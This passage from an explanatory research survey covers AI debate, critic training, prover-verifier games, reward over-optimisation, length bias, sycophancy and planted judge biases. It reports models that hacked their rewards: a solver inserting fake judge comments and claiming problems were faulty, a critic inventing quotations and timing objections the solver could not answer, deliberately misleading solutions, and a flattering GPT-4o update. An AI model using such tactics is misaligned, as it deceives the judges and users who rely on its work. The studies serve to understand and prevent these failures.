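The final judge made no wrong acceptances, but it rejected 70% of the ideas that the experts considered matches and was less accurate overall. Salimi and colleagues chose it because they regard wrong acceptances as the main cause of reward hacking. This choice makes the reward signal sparse. If three in ten drafts were real matches, the judge would reward about 9% of drafts, and nearly half of all groups of eight would receive no reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

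The perfect precision is also less certain than it looks. The reported figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were matches and that the final judge accepted about 17 of them in a run. If 15% of its acceptances were wrong on average, as with the single judge, a run of 17 would still contain no mistakes about 6% of the time. The team also used these 177 cases to choose among more than 50 sets of instructions and several combinations of roles, which tends to inflate the winner's score.

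Removing the analyst from the four-role design reduced precision to 0.78, and removing the evaluator reduced recall to 0.03. Removing the critic had less effect, leaving precision at 0.90 and recall at 0.32. Adding another critic and another analyst gave a precision of 0.92 but a recall of only 0.20. On this task, breaking the idea into parts helped more than having a critic object to it.

Experts rated ideas for 30 open questions with no published answer. After training, the model's average rating rose from 2.83 to 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and from 2.93 to 3.38 for effectiveness, but fell from 3.29 to 3.13 for feasibility. The trained model produced ten ideas for each question and picked the one it judged most novel, so some of the gain may come from that choice. The different judges were compared only on their verdicts on the labelled ideas, without training a model with each one, so it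 is unknown whether the argument between analysts produced better ideas than a single judge would have.

Having the published idea makes the verdict much easier, because finding a resemblance is simpler than assessing originality. But a good proposal earns nothing if it differs from the published one. A reference text would work well for checking the facts in a response to the Moon request, but for a ghost story it would reward the writing model for retelling one particular story.

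### What a critic can establish

None of these experiments tested whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts on a story. But the useful criticisms on code and puzzles gave the judge something to check, which suggests that a judge could use the same kind of criticism on a story. The following remarks are invented.

| Critic's remark | What the judge can check | What remains a matter of opinion |
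|---|---|---|
| "The Earth's shadow does not cause the phases." | Whether the claim is true | How many points the error should cost |
| "The limit is 150 words and this toast has 190." | The number of words | Very little |
| "The first and last paragraphs both contain 'time flies'." | Whether the phrase is there, and where | Whether it will bother the guests |
| "The ending depends on a brother who has not appeared before." | Whether he appears earlier | Whether the surprise is worth it |
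| "The story is dull." | Nothing definite | All of it |

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a greeting for someone about to have surgery wished that the operation would be as gentle as a spring breeze. The advocate praised the poetic comparison, and the critic objected that it might make light of something serious. The judge can check that the comparison is there, but to decide whether it is a merit or a fault, it has to predict how a worried patient would take it.

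A critic can often make an opinion more specific. "The story is dull" might become "the first line gives away who the ghost is, and nothing afterwards changes our view of her". The judge can now check both claims, but they don't prove that the story is dull, since plenty of good stories reveal their ending at the start.

A critic's unsupported opinions could still affect training. If its objections were mainly to quiet stories and the judge's scores followed them, training would push the writing model towards noisier ones.

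Some precautions take little effort. A program can require the critic to quote the passage it objects to and discard any criticism whose quotation doesn't appear in the draft. Elasky and colleagues also recommend letting critics agree, and measuring a critic's advantage over the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on the critic. Labels are easy to obtain for facts and word limits, but labels for dullness would have to come from readers, and the critic would need to predict readers' choices better than the judge already does.

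## Training the writer and the critic against each other

A writing model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a critic that never changes. If the critic tends to overlook wrong dates, for example, the model can learn that wrong dates aren't penalized. Debate training also rewards the critic whenever the judge sides with it, so the critic benefits from finding whatever kinds of error have started to go unnoticed.

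### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI models, with a person as judge.

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which player gave the most true and useful information.
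5. One player's gain is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two players debating where someone should go on holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge could change their mind after every statement, so the game doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure. After training, the model can answer without debating.

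Later experiments often give the players different jobs. The writing model produces a draft, the critic objects to it, and the judge votes several times on whether to accept it. If $r$ is the share of votes for the draft, the writing model's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. For example, if six of eight votes are for the draft, the writing model gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Suppose Draft B, which blames the Earth's shadow for the Moon's phases, wins seven of eight votes when the critic criticizes only its style. The critic then learns to point out that a half Moon and the Sun are often in the sky together. The draft's votes drop to one, and the writing model's reward falls from 0.875 to 0.125. The same objection does not work against Draft A, which gives the right cause, so training makes explanations like Draft A more probable.

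### How a short argument can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show why the judge may not need to check everything. Suppose a player claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The player must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The player must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

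In logical notation, a game with one answer and one objection asks whether

$$
\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1
$$

This means that there is an answer $x$ to question $q$ such that, for every objection $y$ the opponent raises, the judge $H$ still accepts $x$. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that, if both players play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class includes problems whose full solutions would be far too long for the judge to read. They present the proof as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

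### What the argument assumes

The case for debate rests on the claim that refuting a lie in this game is easier than telling one. We can break that claim into three premises:

- A false answer contains a fault that someone could point out.
- A capable critic can find the fault.
- A judge weaker than both players can recognise the fault once the critic has shown it.

If all three hold, the writing model does best by writing correct drafts. The judge must also be able to dismiss faults the critic invents, or correct drafts will lose too.

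It is easiest to accept that a wrong answer contains a fault when the subject is mathematics, where the answer must come from a misreading or a wrong step. But finding the fault can be much harder than knowing it exists. For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but if it is the product of two large primes, finding them may be impractical. A dishonest player can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ranges, and say that each range contains none. One of these claims about the ranges is false, but neither player can tell which, so the critic can't point the judge to the error.

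Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) has the critic estimate the probability that each step is true instead of finding the false one, and the other player has to challenge those estimates. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument must hold, and the critic gives each one a 99% chance. If nobody can find the false step, nobody can show that a particular estimate is badly wrong. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is only about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

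An honest argument with the same structure would also get 37%. The guarantee therefore requires an honest argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in probability. Many good arguments meet this requirement because several independent reasons support their conclusion, but a long proof in which every step matters does not.

Early experiments mostly tested whether the judge could recognise the truth, using questions about a story that the judge couldn't read but the debaters could quote. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this situation, but a 2024 study led by Kenton found weaker effects when the judge could see all the material. Some of the early benefit therefore came from giving the judge missing evidence.

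Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the debaters, using a version of direct preference optimization. The judge again saw only the quotations. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, and a team member reports in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that no other method they tried had a significant effect on the judge's accuracy. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the study couldn't show whether training teaches a model to choose better answers.

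### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested that in August 2026, with the same two models as in their pairwise experiment. This time they trained the stronger model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker model, Flash Lite, stayed fixed and judged each solution eight times. The problems resembled those of the AIME. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

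Both players reasoned in private, so the judge saw only the solution and the critique. The reward again did not use the correct answers, except in one run that showed what training with an answer key could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

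Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

$$
\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45
$$

That percentage is uncertain because only one run used the answer key. If that run's peak had been one point higher, the share would have been about 37%, and if it had been one point lower, about 57%. The other two accuracies come from three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the comparison, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

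Without a critic, the share of correct solutions fell after its peak even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. The researchers could find each run's best point only because they had the answers. A developer without an answer key would probably train past the peak, and would then lose much more accuracy without the critic than the two-point difference between the peaks.

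They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$
\text{MCC}=\frac{A_cR_w-A_wR_c}{\sqrt{(A_c+A_w)(R_c+R_w)(A_c+R_c)(A_w+R_w)}}
$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the corresponding numbers that it rejected. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. As with macro-F1, a judge can't score well just by accepting nearly everything. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

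The solver trained without a critic learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to the mathematics. It used an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were faulty, and added comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty.

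Such tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, reward hacking began sooner. They suggest that the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on many different problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A phrase that raises a judge's score for an explanation of the Moon could also work on an explanation of tides.

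### A weaker judge and one more turn

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. This made the judge unlikely to solve the problems itself, and debate helped more. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer with one critique than with none, and adding a reply from the solver helped further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique.

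With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found for untrained critics. The reply seems to help only when the judge needs more help than one critique provides.

Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, so the gains did not come from honest argument. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. With the normal judge, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because it received reward only for votes against the solver.

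The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still improved about as much.

A solver can learn to produce correct solutions even when false criticism misleads the judge, because many training algorithms compare a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose false criticism reduces a correct solution's share of votes from 0.9 to 0.3, and a wrong solution's from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher than wrong ones, so the solver learns to produce them. A dishonest critic does more damage when its attacks work better against good drafts than bad ones.

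Kenton and colleagues also tested how easily a critic can convince a judge of the truth. They kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critiques may have swayed the judge too little, or the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from. A critic that can tell a solution is wrong may still fail to convince a weaker judge.

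### Why the critic has a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism whether or not it was right. If the critic always wins all eight votes, every solution gets a reward of 0 and the solver has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a set length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced enough for the solver to learn, but at 150 words the critic already used more emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The researchers think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

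The word limit may not leave the critic room to explain a subtle error. The objection about the half Moon fits easily into 50 words. But a critic of a long story might need to quote three earlier scenes and explain how a character's final choice contradicts them, and it would be easier to fill 150 words with complaints about adjectives.

### Two less favourable results

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly regardless of their quality, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve of a solution in the first and reject it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

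According to Kenton and colleagues, that experiment used easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve, and gave its players much less room to reason. These differences may explain why the judge got worse, but the lack of an effective restriction on the critic may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated the judge until they limited how much it could write.

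The other result casts doubt on whether the critic needs training. In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by generating many texts and selecting from them. They used 28 questions, which were programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts per question and cost about $500. A weaker model scored the texts.

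The method, called best-of-$n$, draws $n$ texts at random and keeps the one that scores highest. If a text ranks $k$th from the bottom among $N$, the chance of keeping it is

$$
\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n
$$

With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. A larger $n$ simulates more training. The researchers could apply selection to the solver alone, or also to the critic by choosing the critiques that most reduced the solver's score.

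On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic raised accuracy. Selecting the critic's most effective arguments made no further measurable difference in any of the three areas. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs. Critics that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. The results may conflict because best-of-$n$ can select only from texts the model already writes, one question at a time. In real training, the solver can discover a trick and use it on every question, and only a critic that is also training can adapt. But Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs, and Arcadia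 Alignment says that its method could have missed a small benefit. A fair test would train two solvers for equally long with the same judge, one against a fixed critic and one against a critic that learns.

### Training solutions that a weaker reader can check

A related method trains the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. They alternated between training a small verifier to recognise correct solutions and training a larger model to write solutions the verifier would accept. The larger model had to write a correct solution half the time and a wrong one that looked correct the other half. Each new verifier's training included the misleading solutions from earlier rounds.

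The reward that worked best was

$$
R=\begin{cases}c\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch. The value of $c$ is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the honest role, wrong for the deceptive one) and −1 if it doesn't. A correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average therefore gets −1, so the honest role has to write solutions that are easy to check as well as right.

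The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When they trained the model only to get answers right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. When they trained it with the verifier, people became more accurate as training went on, even though the verifier was a small language model. By the end, people could judge its solutions as easily as the starting model's, and more of the solutions were correct.

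The clearer model was less accurate, solving about 60% of the test problems compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Training worked with verifiers whose original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the solver's. It became unstable with a verifier a tenth the size of the smallest of these, and a verifier as large as the solver did not become harder to fool.

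Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the final answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained to do both jobs reached 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the difference. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

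Dividing the work like this could suit explanations. One model would establish what causes the Moon's phases, and another would explain it in words that a weaker reader can check. But both studies define clarity as how easily a reader can tell whether an answer is right. A twelve-year-old needs to understand why the Moon is a crescent tonight, and an explanation could be easy to check without teaching that.

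### People as judges

Irving and colleagues planned to use human judges and to train models to imitate their verdicts, because human time is expensive. People might resist the tricks that worked on Flash Lite, but recent evidence on persuasion gives reason to doubt it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for policies in text conversations with members of the British public. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition.

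The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than those debaters did. In a second study, the debaters had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. It had been averaging 294 words a message and replying in under a second. When the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed, its lead disappeared.

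Those longer messages contained more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a larger share of a persuader's claims were false. That share had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

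Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble a writing model's defence of its own draft more than a debate. An opponent might have exposed the false claims, but refuting a claim takes longer than making one, and an opponent with 150 words can't answer 37 of them. The AI lost its lead under a length limit, which fits Kenton and colleagues' experience with their critic. People's views also moved a long way back over time, but that would do little to protect training, because the reward depends on the verdict straight after the argument.

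### Disputes that no fact can settle

Debate works best on the parts of writing that can be checked. Debaters can narrow a dispute about a story's continuity to two quoted sentences, just as they can narrow a dispute about the Earth's shadow to a claim about where it points. Irving and colleagues also suggest that debaters could reveal short passages from a text too long for the judge to read, provided they can't misquote it. A judge could assess a novel's plot this way, though probably not its pace.

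Suppose a ghost story ends quietly and the critic calls the ending weak. The writing model replies that the restraint suits the narrator, and the critic answers that readers of ghost stories want a fright. Further turns can add considerations, but they don't narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. The holiday example has the same limit. The players can establish whether the passport will arrive, but the judge still has to decide whether warm weather matters more than mountains.

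In such a dispute, the reward depends partly on which style is easier to attack. Suppose readers like a quiet story and an eventful one equally. If the critic's arguments leave the quiet story with three of eight votes and the eventful one with five, the rewards are 0.375 and 0.625, and training favours eventful stories. A critic that learns will also get better at making whichever objection wins most often. The writing model could learn to write stories that take no risks, because those are hard to fault.

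Kenton and colleagues share some of these doubts. They expect a model judge to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible argument when there is no objective answer. They also don't know why debate kept their judge's verdicts stable, or why accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the answer key. They measured accuracy only by final answers, so a solution could count as correct despite faulty reasoning, which would matter a great deal in an explanation.

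Stories have no answer key, so readers' choices would have to serve as the standard. At several points in training, readers would compare new drafts without seeing the critic's arguments, and the judge would compare the same drafts with and without those arguments. The critic is helping if its arguments bring the judge's choices closer to the readers'. If the critic wins more often while the judge agrees less with readers, the critic has learned to exploit the judge.

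## What happens when a model is trained hard against the reward

Without a critic, the accuracy of Google DeepMind's solver rose for a while and then fell, although its reward kept rising. Researchers have seen the same pattern when the reward came from preference models, rubrics and users' ratings. They use the term over-optimisation for this pattern, in which a higher reward goes with worse work past some point.

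### Why average accuracy is not enough

A test set measures a scorer's errors on ordinary drafts, where overrated and underrated drafts roughly balance. Training a model against the scorer makes high-scoring drafts more common. Because a draft is more likely to score high if the scorer overrates it, the share of overrated drafts grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. Suppose a draft's score $s$ is its quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$ that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. If $\mu$ is the average quality, the expected quality of a draft with score $s$ is

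$$
\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}
$$

If quality has three times the variance of the error, a draft that scores 4 points above average is typically only 3 points better. Selecting for higher scores still improves the writing, but quality rises less than the scores do.

This kind of random error therefore can't explain a decline in quality. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the drafts become more unusual. Suppose a scorer was trained on explanations of the Moon's phases that were 100 to 200 words long, and the longer ones usually won because they left less out. "Longer is better" holds within that range. The training examples included no 900-word explanations, but the same rule gives them very high scores. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

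### Where the peak lies

Measuring the decline with human readers would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller scorers on most of these. They then optimised a writing model against the smaller scorers and treated the large model's score as the true score.

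They measured how far the writing model had moved by $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The true score, set to 0 at the start, followed

$$
R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\quad\text{for the best of } n \text{ drafts,}
\qquad
R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}
$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer and on the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the writing improves and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. (Here $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The peak is where the slope is zero:

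$$
\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}
$$

$$
\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\quad R(d^*)=\beta d^*
$$

We can calculate the distance exactly when the program picks the best of $n$ drafts. Suppose a draft outscores a fraction $u$ of everything the model might write. Picking the best of $n$ makes that draft $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the drafts picked gives

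$$
\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}
$$

For the best of 16, that is $2.7726-0.9375\approx 1.84$, so $d\approx 1.35$. The last column below uses invented constants, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, which put the peak at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 drafts.

| Drafts to pick from | KL | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

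Picking the best of 16 drafts already achieves about four fifths of the possible gain. Sampling too many drafts does little harm here, because each further increase in $d$ takes far more of them.

Reinforcement learning has no such slowdown. Without a KL penalty, the KL distance in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the true score would peak at $d\approx 4.5$ and return to its starting level at $d\approx 12.2$. Beyond that, the trained model would write worse than the original.

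Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more comparisons led to higher true scores, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A larger writing model gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance. The main limitation is that the "true" score came from another scorer, so the experiment leaves out the errors that arise when people's recorded choices differ from what they want.

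### What later work changed

Rafailov and colleagues had left open what happens when direct preference optimization continues for too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods of this type, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Quality evidently still peaks and then declines without a separate scorer.

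Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, a writing model that moves a KL distance of at most $K$ can improve by no more than

$$
\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}
$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among drafts, and $p$ is the share of possible drafts that suit a given request. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, increasing it further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only $\log 2\approx 0.7$ to the distance the developer can safely allow.

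Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter scorer rather than by people. For the smallest of their three trained scorers, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak very closely ($R^2=0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). The results mainly rule out faster growth, since a peak proportional to $M$ fitted badly (0.571). The larger collections also covered more requests, so variety may account for some of the gain. The tests selected or reweighted finished drafts instead of training a writing model.

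### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a rising reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models against preference models for three kinds of request. They grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the increase in reward remained among answers of similar length. The share that remained was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

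They also replaced the scorer with a reward for coming close to a target length. On the general questions, model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the preference model. Even if the judges favoured length, that can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight drafts from the starting model gave longer answers (141 tokens on average, compared with 118) but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers.

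Newer models still grow wordier with training, and Jia and colleagues' preference model encouraged long self-justifications. But length seems to explain less of the improvement than it used to. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the change in length depended on what the model was trained on. Its answers on a general chat test averaged 668 tokens before training, 400 after training with a preference model on mathematics, and 729 after training with the same kind of reward on chat requests. Correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended requests by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points and left their ranking unchanged.

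### Flattery

A user who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases may prefer a reply that agrees. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this tendency in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It described each pair of replies by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful replies.

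*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user was right. The preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The bias towards flattery in such data is therefore small and uneven, but training could still turn it into a large change because each round makes the favoured replies a little more common.

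The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and withdrew after users complained of excessive flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

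That can happen even if the primary scorer doesn't change. Suppose the primary scorer gives a flattering reply 1 point less than a plain one, while the thumbs data give it 2 points more. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary scorer and 0.1 on the thumbs data, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall ($-0.9+0.2=-0.7$). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher ($-0.6+0.8=0.2$), and training starts to favour it.

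OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the thumbs data alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time, usually before the user has acted on it.

The checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with users had gone well. That trial also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was a poor check on a reward built from them.

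### Formatting and other planted biases

Headings, bullet points and bold type help readers navigate a long explanation but are out of place in a toast. There is less evidence on formatting than on length, and the correction in *Where and What to Reward?* combined the two. In the clearest experiment, researchers deliberately gave a judge a preference for a particular layout.

That experiment comes from a study by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They split a rubric judge's score into three parts:

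$$
J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon
$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the draft's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking means $B$ rises on average during training while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. In ordinary training nobody can see these parts separately, so Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the draft.

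They tried four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise like that in Draft C, and a specific layout. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of requests, one for following instructions and one for medical conversations. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to when the gap between the biased and ordinary scores was widening and the feature was spreading among high-scoring drafts.

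| Requests | Planted feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful drafts before any hacking began. A value below 1 means it was more common in the unsuccessful ones. Hacking tended to start sooner in runs where the feature was already more common in successful drafts, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

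Models took longest to learn self-praise, and it did the most damage. The medical model scored 42.8 on its own test before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Such damage may not show up on a general test marked by a language model. On Arena-Hard, one such test, the model trained on instructions scored 10.5 with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 without a planted bias.

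The layout spread unusually slowly. The untrained model produced it only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger model might not have this difficulty. The experiment shows how a bias towards formatting can spread through a model's writing, but not how strong that bias is in the judges developers use.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests, while equally strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. A stronger judge would not fix this, because the rubric would still lack the same criteria.

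### Signs to watch during training

Reward rises in both good and bad runs, so the reward curve can't reveal the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check to use during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers to requests unlike those in training. The developer tracks the gap between their scores, and also how many criteria the training judge counts as met but the stronger judge does not.

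*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a typical failure in which the reward holds steady or climbs while the KL distance grows, the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical, and a separate judge's scores fall. Milder cases are harder to notice.

Tests that a program can mark are useful even for a writing model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), training against a preference model raised one model's creative-writing score, as marked by GPT-4.1, from 47.5 to 80.6. But its score on IFBench, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1.

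| Sign | A simple way to measure it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while another judge's marks fall | Mark the same drafts with both judges at regular intervals | The other judge has biases of its own |
| Drafts get longer | Track the median length for a fixed set of requests | The early drafts left things out |
| Openings repeat | Count the drafts that share their first five words | The form calls for it, as in a letter |
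| Drafts break more instructions | Check word limits and required phrases by program | The new requests are harder |

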